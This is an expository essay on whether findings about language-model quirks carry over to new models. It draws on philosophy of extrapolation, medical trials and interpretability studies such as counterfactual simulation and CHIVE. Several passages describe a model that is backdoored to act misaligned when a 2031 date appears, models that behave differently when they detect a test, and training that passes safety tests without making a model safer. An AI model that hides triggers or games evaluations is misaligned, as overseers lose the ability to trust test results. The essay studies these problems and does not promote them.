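The last row is necessary because, as Lin writes, evidence of reliability expires with each new version. Unannounced changes are a reason to retest between releases too. If they occur at random and at the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues found, an endpoint has about a 7% chance of changing in any month. A monthly test costs little compared with running a product that depends on behavior the model no longer shows. Repeating the same requests makes changes easier to notice, but adding a few new ones will help show whether the original 60 still represent what customers send.

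### Models that do not exist yet

Testing every model available in December 2026 would cover the whole current population but would not give a random sample of future models. The prediction interval for a ninth model applies to a model released the following year only if that model differs from the eight tested models in the same way as they differ from each other. More tests of current models can't confirm this.

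There are good reasons to doubt that a quirk will survive in later models. Developers change tokenizers, training data and reasoning settings, and try to remove quirks that people report, as OpenAI did with the goblins and apparently with glitch tokens. Documenting a quirk may therefore make it less likely to survive.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines studies that use language models in place of human participants. In the largest comparison it discusses, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 experiments, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A researcher who checked only whether the models reproduced known effects would have trusted them far too much. The paper concludes that such checks give no statistical guarantee for a new setting, and it prefers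 methods that combine the model's answers with some data from the people of interest. The equivalent for a quirk is to run at least a small test on the new model once it is available.

A tester can check how well earlier extrapolations worked, for instance by calculating a prediction interval from models released up to 2025 and counting how many of the 2026 models fall inside it. A good record would be encouraging, but relying on it for 2027 models assumes that models will keep changing in about the same way. Any claim about future models needs some assumption about what will stay the same, and the tester has to defend that assumption with evidence other than the sample.

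## Arguments about when the cause must be known

Anyone who applies a result beyond the population its statistical bound covers needs a reason to expect it to hold there. Philosophers, statisticians and medical researchers have argued for decades about whether that reason must include knowledge of the cause, and if so, how much.

### Why some regularities support predictions

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman called a regularity *projectible* if its known cases support predictions about new ones. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us some evidence that other pieces will too, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to think that the other men in the room are. Goodman showed that it is surprisingly hard to say which regularities are projectible.

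His best-known example uses an invented word, *grue*. A stone is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after 2050. Examining more emeralds today can't show which is true, because each green one fits both statements.

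Goodman's answer was that people have long made predictions with "green" but never with "grue". This helps less with language models, because the terms people use to describe their behavior have a short history and some have already failed. For example, Sclar and colleagues found that capital letters in the prompt format helped on one task and hurt on another, even though "works better with capital letters" sounds like a natural description of a format.

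A geologist has a better reason to reject "grue", which is that traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green and the date has no effect on their color. Nobody can assume that the date has no effect on a language model. One of the models that Zhao and colleagues trained was usually misaligned when a date in 2031 appeared in the system prompt, and rarely otherwise. A tester who never tried that date would have seen the model behave well almost always, which fits both "this model behaves well" and "this model behaves well except in 2031". Thousands more tests without the date would not have shown which was true, but checking the training data would have.

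Causal knowledge can therefore be necessary, but the example requires little of it. The tester has to know that the date matters but doesn't need to know how the model processes it.

### Carrying an effect to a setting with known differences

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out what someone must know to *transport* a causal finding, which means applying it in a setting that differs in known ways from the one where researchers measured it. They complain that researchers prefer to list "threats", or ways a result might fail elsewhere, and rarely state the assumptions under which it would hold, because listing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism.

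Their main example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the effect in New York follows from

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

Here P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of outcome y in Los Angeles when the experimenters give treatment x to people in age group z. The "do" means that the experimenters imposed the treatment rather than observing who chose it. P*(z) is the share of age group z in New York, and the asterisk stands for the new population. The formula keeps the effect for each age group and replaces only the mix of ages.

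It works in the same way for prompts. Suppose a format raises a model's score by 12 points on items that need a long answer and by 2 points on items that need a short one. The average gain depends on the mix:

- 80% long answers: 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 points
- 20% long answers: 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 points

A company that knows its own mix of long and short answers can use this calculation without knowing why the format helps more with long ones. But it must assume that the format also adds 12 points on its long answers and 2 on its short ones. That assumption fails if its items differ from the tested ones in another way that changes the effect, such as their language. The calculation also can't estimate the effect on a type of item that nobody tested.

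Choosing the wrong z can make the prediction worse than making no adjustment. Suppose the company can't tell in advance which questions need long answers, so it uses question length as a substitute. In the original test, the long questions were exactly the ones that needed long answers. The company then finds that 80% of its customers' questions are long, compared with 20% in the test.

| Setting | Long questions | Items that need long answers | True gain from the format |
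|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 20% | 20% | 4 points |
| Customers write wordier questions | 80% | 20% | 4 points |
| Customers need longer answers | 80% | 80% | 10 points |

Reweighting by question length predicts a gain of 10 points in both new settings, but that is correct only if customers really need longer answers. The company can't find out which setting it is in by counting long questions. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with an example in which language skills stand in for age, and conclude that carrying a result over to a new setting is a causal problem that statistics alone can't solve.

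The formula changes again if the treatment affects z. Suppose a format helps by getting the model to write out its reasoning more often. In the original model, 80% of answers under this format include reasoning. Answers with reasoning are right 90% of the time and answers without it 60%, so the score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. In a newer model, only 30% of answers under the format include reasoning. If nothing else differs, the correct weight is P*(z | x), the share of each type of answer in the newer model under that format, and the predicted score is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69%. A tester can make this prediction by counting the newer model's answers with reasoning, without grading any. The prediction will be wrong if the newer model reasons better, or if either model writes out its reasoning mainly on hard questions.

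Pearl and Bareinboim record such assumptions in a *selection diagram*. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a mark points to each variable that may be produced differently in the two settings. Leaving out a mark means assuming that the variable is produced the same way in both. If every variable has a mark, an experiment in one setting gives no information about the other. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) presents a procedure that decides whether transport is possible for any such diagram and gives the formula if it is.

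So transport requires less than a full mechanism, since the user has to know which steps may differ but not how each step works. But Pearl and Bareinboim say that a researcher must know which processes made the two populations differ, and they admit that this is more demanding than knowing the causes at work in a single population. For two language models from different companies, an outsider would often have to mark nearly every variable as one that may differ.

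### The extrapolator's circle

It is hard to know whether a step works the same way in a setting no one has studied. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To apply a finding from rats to humans, researchers need to know that the relevant mechanism is similar in humans, but if they already knew that much about humans, they wouldn't need to study rats.

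One way to avoid the circle is to assume that findings carry over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where we know least, because someone who knows nothing about two systems knows of no differences between them. The objection applies to anyone who expects a quirk to appear in a new model just because nobody has yet reported a relevant change.

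Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*, which *Models and mechanisms* also proposes for animal research. Researchers work out the whole process in the animal, then compare only the stages where humans are likely to differ in relevant ways. A late stage is especially informative if every earlier difference would show up there.

Steel's example is aflatoxins, poisons from mold that cause liver cancer in rats but not in mice. To learn which animal was the better guide to humans, researchers compared how the three species break down the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, and even faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Without tracing the entire path from poison to tumor in humans, researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model. The prediction that GPT-5 would misread certain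 glitch tokens had a similar basis. The researcher knew that GPT-5 shared a tokenizer with gpt-oss, but knew little else about GPT-5's internals.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that either reweighting or process tracing avoids the circle in economics, where researchers want to predict what a policy will do in a new place. Populations can differ in how common a relevant variable is, how strongly it changes the effect, or whether it matters at all. Reweighting adjusts only for how common it is. Khosrowi gives the example of extra tutoring, which may help students in one school but harm them in another, where classmates look down on students who need it.

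His algebra fits the prompt format as well. If W is the share of items that need a long answer, the average gain from the format is

b + g · W, with b = 2 and g = 10.

Setting W to 0.8 or 0.2 gives the earlier gains of 10 and 4 points. In another model, however, g might be 0 because that model handles long answers well in any format, so the gain would be 2 points whatever the mix. A tester would have to try the format on that model to find g. That experiment would measure the gain directly, so the original finding would add nothing.

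Khosrowi argues that the aflatoxin case was unusually favorable to process tracing. Many people had already eaten contaminated food and had a higher rate of liver cancer, though many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Researchers only had to decide whether aflatoxin was responsible for an effect they could already see. He calls this *attributive* extrapolation. In *predictive* extrapolation, nobody in the new population has received the treatment yet, so it has left no traces to compare. He thinks the quantitative data economists prefer can't show whether the populations are similar enough, and suggests economists also use qualitative evidence.

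When OpenAI investigated its models' goblin habit, it was looking for the cause of a quirk they already had. Predicting whether next year's model will have a similar quirk is harder. Knowing the training cause helps if the developer discloses whether it has kept or removed the reward responsible, but outsiders rarely get that information.

### Drugs with unknown mechanisms, and a plausible mechanism that misled doctors

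Medicine offers examples for both sides. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, decades before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century and still don't fully understand how it works. In both cases, doctors were right to rely on experience with large numbers of patients.

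Knowing how a treatment works doesn't always reveal its limits. In the 1980s, studies of sick children linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that can follow a viral infection. Researchers had known for roughly a decade that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, but that knowledge hadn't exposed the danger.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning against trusting a plausible mechanism. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if their heart often produces extra, irregular beats. Some drugs suppress these beats, so doctors expected them to save lives and prescribed them widely. CAST enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed, then randomly assigned them to stay on a drug or take a placebo. In 1991, Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide.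 After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

The doctors were right that the drugs would suppress irregular beats, but wrong to infer that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. Pearl and Bareinboim analyze this kind of mistake in general terms. When a measurement predicts an outcome, people are tempted to control the measurement directly, and it may then stop predicting the outcome. A treatment may also affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the measurement. The same can happen when a developer trains a model until it passes a safety test. A good score may have been a sign of safe behavior before the training, but the training can raise the score without making the model safer.

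Drawing on medicine, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue in a thesis first published in 2007 that to establish that one thing causes another, we normally need evidence both that the two are correlated and that some mechanism connects them and could account for the correlation. Without a mechanism, a correlation may come from chance or from a hidden common cause. Defenders of the thesis can easily accept CAST, which is often described as a victory of trials over mechanisms, because nobody had established the mechanism by which the drugs were supposed to prevent deaths. They can also accept aspirin, since the thesis requires only good evidence that a suitable mechanism exists, not a description of how it works.

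In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) argue that philosophers and doctors expect too much of mechanisms when they apply a trial's results to new patients. Our understanding of mechanisms is often incomplete and may remain so. It comes from tightly controlled laboratory conditions and may not apply outside them. Mechanisms can also behave paradoxically. In separate work, Howick accepts mechanistic reasoning as evidence where researchers can overcome such problems.

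All three problems have appeared in language models. Anthropic's tracing method is incomplete, and most tests of persona features used conditions far from those of commercial training. The paradoxical results are the most worrying for anyone who hopes to control a model through its internals. Li and colleagues, for example, made one model more misaligned by removing a "misalignment direction" they had found in another copy of it.

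Russo and Williamson's requirement is almost too easy to meet for a quirk with a known trigger. A model computes its output from its input, so some mechanism must connect the two, and a controlled experiment can show that the trigger makes a difference. But the same mechanism may not operate under other conditions, and Howick and colleagues' caution on that point seems justified.

### Where models differ from patients

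The comparison with medicine is in some ways too pessimistic about models. A trial like CAST takes years and causes deaths, while a tester can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon. The tester can also give the same model both the treatment and the placebo, each in a fresh conversation, so there are no differences between patients to average out. A tester with access to the weights can do more. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that researchers can perform any conceivable experiment on a network and observe all its effects, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

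Easy tests also make the extrapolator's circle less of a problem. The circle is serious when researchers can't study the target directly, as with poisons in humans, but a company that wonders whether a format will help its new model can just try it. If the effect appears, the company doesn't need to know whether the mechanism is the same as in the old model. Knowing the cause is therefore unnecessary for many everyday uses, but it becomes important for targets that nobody can test adequately, such as models that don't exist yet, failures too rare to sample, and prompts that an attacker will design later.

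In other ways the comparison with aspirin is too optimistic. Aspirin has been the same substance since 1899, and human bodies have changed little, so old evidence about it still applies. Claude Opus 5 had a successor within months. When models change this often, evidence from use can't accumulate for decades, so people who rely on their unexplained behaviors lack much of the support that doctors had for using drugs they didn't understand.

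Frequent model replacement is also a problem for people who study mechanisms. Kästner and Crook discuss the objection that companies release models faster than anyone can explain them. They reply that an explanation of one model may carry over to others, because networks that solve the same difficult tasks efficiently should develop similar solutions and developers increasingly use similar architectures. This is plausible for broad abilities but less convincing for quirks, which often come from details of the training data or tokenizer that differ between models with the same architecture.

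A model may also recognize that someone is testing it and change its behavior. Patients in a trial may guess which pill they received, which is partly why placebos exist, but a patient's liver breaks down aflatoxin the same way whether or not a researcher is watching. Friedman and Duede (2026) acknowledge in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that studies of model behavior must allow for models responding strategically when observed.

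This is a practical form of Goodman's problem. "The model refuses dangerous requests" and "the model refuses dangerous requests when it detects a test" predict the same results on every test that the model detects, so more tests of that kind can't distinguish them. A tester can make the tests more realistic or examine real conversations, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT. Neither requires knowledge of the mechanism, but both leave some doubt about whether the model can still tell when it is being tested. Finding an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use would help, because researchers could suppress it and see whether the refusals continue.

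### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to identify which internal computations produce a network's behavior. Its supporters and critics disagree about how much it can contribute to safety, though less than the titles of their papers suggest.

Kästner and Crook argue that testing alone can't secure safety in high-stakes uses, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Their example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label with the word "phone" on it. They hadn't predicted this mistake from ordinary reliability tests. Researchers also found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and similar ones easy to predict.

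CLIP shows how knowing a mechanism can suggest what to test. It is weaker evidence that testers need to know the mechanism, since someone who merely suspected the fault could have found it with an apple and a pen. Kästner and Crook's stronger example is curve detection in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues concluded that its early layers combine simple edge detectors into line detectors, and then line detectors into curve detectors. To check this, they set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand according to their explanation, and it responded to images much as the original did. A badly mistaken explanation would be very unlikely to pass this test. But the original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and recognizing a curve is much simpler than deciding whether to refuse a request.

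Kästner and Crook argue that testing needs mechanistic understanding as a complement, but they don't claim that researchers must explain every parameter. They expect recurring patterns to reduce the work and think that a fairly abstract explanation will often be enough. They accept that the effort may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high, and that knowledge of mechanisms won't precisely predict what a model does in every real-world setting.

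*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, disputes that this understanding is within reach. It compares language models to the weather, another complex system, which meteorologists forecast without tracking molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

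The essay also cites disappointing results. A 2020 study found that *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that handle one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and then found that these components explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The essay describes the returns on this work as "roughly nonexistent" and recommends spending less on it.

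The argument from compression is persuasive against explaining a whole model, but particular quirks may have simple causes even in a complicated system. A user who wants to apply a finding elsewhere needs to know which differences affect it, and these may fit in a paragraph. Unusual cases are a problem for testing too. The record also looks less bleak than it did in May 2025. For example, the "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues used to suppress misalignment came from a sparse autoencoder. The Chinchilla result remains a useful warning that mechanisms also have limited scope, so researchers have to test them in more than one format.

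Part of the dispute is over what counts as mechanistic interpretability. The AI Frontiers essay recommends *representation engineering* instead of tracing neurons and circuits. This technique looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them, for example to make a model more honest. Kästner and Crook count it as a form of mechanistic interpretability. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, likewise reject the charge that the field must reduce everything to the smallest parts. Biologists describe mechanisms in cells, organs and whole organisms, and no level is the only correct one. On that view, representation engineering also studies mechanisms, but at a higher level than neurons and circuits.

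Friedman and Duede argue from behavior. They mainly discuss attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. In one such attempt, researchers trained a small classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. Others later showed that a classifier trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, so it hadn't found a general representation of truth. Later versions did better, but Friedman and Duede doubt that any such classifier can distinguish a belief from something the model accepts only for one conversation. To tell the two apart, researchers must test whether the model sticks to the claim when the stakes and the context change.

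Some researchers borrow an analogy from neuroscience. Someone who studied only a feather would never discover flight, and would have to watch birds fly before asking what the feather contributes. For language models, these researchers recommend varying the training, standing instructions, type of prompt, available tools, and amount of earlier conversation. They also want *severe tests*, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. By this standard, 500 refusals of bluntly worded requests are a weak test of resistance to manipulation, because an easily manipulated model might also refuse them.

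Friedman and Duede accept that their approach has a major limitation, its main one: good behavior in one context doesn't guarantee good behavior in another. They think progress should be slow and cautious when the stakes are so high. This is reasonable advice about when to trust a model, but it doesn't solve Kästner and Crook's problem of untried inputs. Williams and colleagues offer the most practical way to combine the two approaches. Researchers look for mechanisms suggested by behavior in unusual cases, and accept a proposed mechanism only if intervening on it changes behavior as expected.

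How much of this work is necessary depends on what happens when the prediction fails. If a photo app sometimes files an apple under "phone", its developer can test a sample of customers' pictures and accept the remaining errors without studying the network's internals. Kästner and Crook imagine a network with a similar weakness scanning luggage for weapons at an airport. Its developer can't sample the pictures that matter, because smugglers will choose them after the system is in place. A developer who knew that written words can override an object's appearance in the network's classifications would know to test labeled weapons before anyone tries to carry one through. The developer would still have to run those tests, and wouldn't know whether the network had other weaknesses.

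## Tests of whether explanations predict behavior in new conditions

To test whether an explanation widens the scope of a finding, researchers can use it to predict what a model will do in new conditions, then check whether their predictions are better than those of someone who doesn't have the explanation. Zhao and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they forecast how far a trained behavior would spread.

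Tests in new conditions can also distinguish between explanations that both fit the old ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model may choose grammatical gender from a direct representation of gender or use a person's profession as a stand-in. Both explanations are reproducible on the original data, but they predict different behavior on unfamiliar data, and only testing those predictions can show which explanation justifies changing the model.

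### Checking a causal variable on unfamiliar inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether a mechanism found on familiar inputs can be used to predict which of a model's answers will be right on unfamiliar ones. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it five tasks. In one, the model reads "Then, Anna and Ben were working at the library. Ben decided to give a book to" and must supply the name that appears only once. In the others, it judges whether a price lies between two limits, names the country of a city, answers multiple-choice exam questions, or follows an instruction to act as if it knows nothing about Harry Potter.

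Earlier researchers had proposed a simple causal model for each task. For the sentence about Anna and Ben, the language model first works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then writes the name in that position. The position is a *causal variable*, because changing it should change the answer. To find where the model stores it, Huang and colleagues looked for a set of directions in the model's internal activity. If the rows of a matrix Q are these directions, they can swap the variable's value between two prompts with

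r_new = r_base − QᵀQ r_base + QᵀQ r_source.

This replaces the part of the activity r_base that lies along the chosen directions with the corresponding part from another prompt. They adjusted Q until these swaps changed the answers as the causal model predicts.

Their first method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses the swap to check a new prompt:

1. Run the model on the new prompt, such as the same sentence with Chinese names, and record its activity along the chosen directions.
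2. Pick familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
3. Insert the recorded activity into each of these and let the model finish its answer.
4. Count how often the answer is the one the causal model predicts.

If the unrepeated name came first in the new prompt, the inserted activity should make the model write the first name in every familiar sentence, even where the second name was correct. If this happens in 18 of 20 sentences, the score is 0.9, and the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right. A low score suggests that the model did not correctly compute the unrepeated name's position.

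*Value probing* takes less computation and needs no swaps once researchers have located the variable. They train a simple classifier on familiar prompts to recognize the variable's value from the model's activity. The score for a new prompt is the highest probability the classifier gives any value. A probability of 0.98 for "first" suggests the model computed a clear value, while 0.55 means the activity lies close to the border between "first" and "second".

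Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that don't use the mechanism. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave its answer. The other trains a classifier, called a *probe*, to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the model's activity at the last token of the prompt. They scored every method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

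On familiar inputs, knowing the mechanism didn't always help. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on the sentences with names, but on prices it scored 0.907 and the probe scored 0.955. The advantage of knowing the mechanism was clearer when Huang and colleagues changed the prompts without changing the task. The table gives seven of the ten changed tests, with the best of four confidence measures in each.

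| Task | Change to the prompt | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities | Japanese labels | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities | Both solved examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions | Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
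| Harry Potter | Longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten tests. Its advantage grew as conditions became less familiar, at least in the task about cities. When both solved examples came from Vietnam, the model got 89% of the answers right, and confidence predicted which ones were right as well as simulation did (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best score from using confidence fell to 0.739, but simulation still scored 0.931.

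Probes predicted better at the locations of the causal variables than at the last token, with average scores of 0.78 and 0.71 over the ten tests. The two locations coincide for exam questions and Harry Potter, so the improvement comes from the other three tasks. However, some activity in early layers strongly affected the answers but predicted poorly whether they were right, probably because the model computes it for both right and wrong answers.

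These methods need a causal model that someone has already worked out. The exam questions range from algebra to law and share little except their multiple-choice format, and on familiar ones simulation did slightly worse than confidence. Simulation also requires running the language model on the new prompt first. This avoids the extrapolator's circle, because it checks whether the mechanism is at work in the new case instead of assuming so. However, while simulation can flag an answer as doubtful, developers can't use it to predict which kinds of prompts will cause trouble.

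### When a model doesn't use its usual circuit

In a related experiment, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models arithmetic problems in numerals, such as "44 + 22 =", and the same problems in words (*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*). Median accuracy fell from 87.4% with numerals to 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish words and 6.8% with Italian words.

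A model's numeric circuit is the 1% of its units that contributed most to its answers in numerals. Its circuit for each language was identified in the same way and checked for overlap with the numeric circuit. Models with more overlap between their numeric and English circuits tended to be more accurate in English (correlation 0.75). The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant.

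The circuit also helped predict individual answers. When a model barely used its numeric circuit on a problem written in words, its answer was almost always wrong, but when it did use the circuit, the answer could still be right or wrong. Measuring circuit use is therefore better for predicting that a model will fail than that it will succeed.

The model's uncertainty about the next token often predicted accuracy as well as the circuit did. In Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty accounted for 11.9% of the variation in English accuracy, compared with 11.0% for the circuit. It was clearly better in Spanish, at 20.4% against 5.3%. The circuit added some information that uncertainty did not. But de Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why the circuit predicts accuracy or when it would stop, so their finding is itself a pattern of unknown scope.

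Model behavior may be less predictable on harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. The first trials, on a model with 8 billion parameters, included two methods that don't start from a known mechanism. A probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's uncertainty was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

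### CHIVE: explaining odd behavior in ordinary conversations

Huang and colleagues chose tasks whose mechanisms other researchers had already studied, but most quirks begin as an odd response that nobody can explain. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a program called CHIVE to investigate such responses automatically. It gives a model thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviors and investigates each with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. For every edit, CHIVE collects another 30 responses and measures how often the behavior still occurs. A judge then checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

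In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short function, randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including max, then adds min. Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, but it gives numbers from 2 to 11. The error occurred in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b". With the names "upper" and "lower", it occurred 57% of the time. Even when a comment in the code explained what the inputs did, the rate was 73%. The trigger is therefore a pair of names that suggest limits, including names other than "max" and "min".

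Karvonen and colleagues then used the experiments to test interpretability tools. Another language model, the *predictor*, read the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded cases in between. With 30 responses per version, the standard error of the difference is at most about 13 points, so chance should rarely cause a true claim to be counted as false.

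Some predictors could also use a tool that reads the studied model's internal activity, up to five times per claim. An *activation oracle* answers questions about the activity, a *natural-language autoencoder* describes it in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active. The table shows the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
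|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's score clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with Qwen3-8B, or when Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better ways to use them.

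The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but rarely how the two were connected. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Vaguer hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they were somewhat informative, but the predictor could already get nearly all of that information from the conversation.

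The tools sometimes misled the predictor. When a user asked what goals streamers set, Gemma looked up a streamer called xqc, a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

In their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Karvonen and colleagues point out that the test is a stand-in for the real use of these tools. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit directly, and a full investigation costs about two dollars. Developers need the tools for questions they can't check this way, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The behaviors were also simpler than those in safety reports, and more sophisticated behaviors may have clearer internal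 representations.

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained models to hide a quirk. The hidden subject often stood out in those models' internal activity because nothing in the prompt mentioned it. Natural quirks are usually caused by something already in the prompt, so success at finding implanted quirks is weak evidence that a tool can explain natural ones.

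Karvonen and colleagues advise readers to treat causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. Anthropic often uses the tools in its safety reports, so this advice also applies to its published conclusions.

### Why the two results are compatible

CHIVE's predictors could read activity but not change it, because a predictor that can intervene could come close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict. Counterfactual simulation, the method that worked best for Huang and colleagues, inserts activity from one prompt into others, so CHIVE's rules would have excluded it. CHIVE therefore isn't evidence against that method.

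Even for methods that only read activity, Huang and colleagues started with much more information than CHIVE's predictors did. They knew which variable mattered and where the model stored it, because they had tested its effect by swapping values. Their probes did better at those locations than at the last token. CHIVE's predictors had to choose which words to examine, then guess which of the many concepts there affected the behavior. Reading alone had a modest advantage, with value probing averaging 0.75 over the ten changed tests and a basic confidence score averaging 0.72.

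The baselines differed too. Huang and colleagues didn't include a strong language model that reads the whole conversation, which is a hard baseline to beat. Such a model might have done well on some of their tasks. But each of their tests included both right and wrong answers to prompts that had been changed in the same way, so the model would have had to tell individual prompts apart.

Researchers could connect the two experiments most directly by finding the causal variable behind some of CHIVE's natural behaviors and giving it to the predictor. This would take far more work than editing the prompts, and it would be worthwhile mainly for behaviors that prompt edits can't settle. The result would also be hardest to check for those behaviors.

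### Whether a mechanism carries over to another model

Even a well-tested causal variable belongs to one network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it means for two models to have the same mechanism and distinguishes five ways they can correspond.

| Axis of correspondence | What the two models would share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
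| Developmental | The point in training when these components appear |
| Positional | The layers where they are found |
| Relational | Their connections to other components |
| Configurational | The region they occupy in the space of possible weights |

Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on a very simple component. *Attention heads* let a model use information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one, and a *1-back head* attends mostly to the token immediately before. If A_h(i, j) is the attention that head h pays from token i to token j in a text of n tokens, its 1-back score is

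R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i − 1).

Trott measured this score in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions trained with different random seeds, which set the starting weights among other things. All the models were trained on the same data, and Trott examined each at 16 points in training.

The timing was very consistent. Strong 1-back attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation across all the models. In larger models, this attention appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached higher scores. The position of the heads varied much more. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, and their position showed little agreement between model sizes.

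The 95% is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Trott tracked the highest score of any head, and curves that all start low, rise at about the same time and stay high will fit a common curve well. Trott also acknowledges that the study measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

*What, Where, and How* (2026) found that two models that process computer code had dedicated circuits for the same concepts, but the layers that processed those concepts and the way the circuits built up differed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that even within one model, a circuit identified on one variant of a task may reproduce the model's behavior poorly on another.

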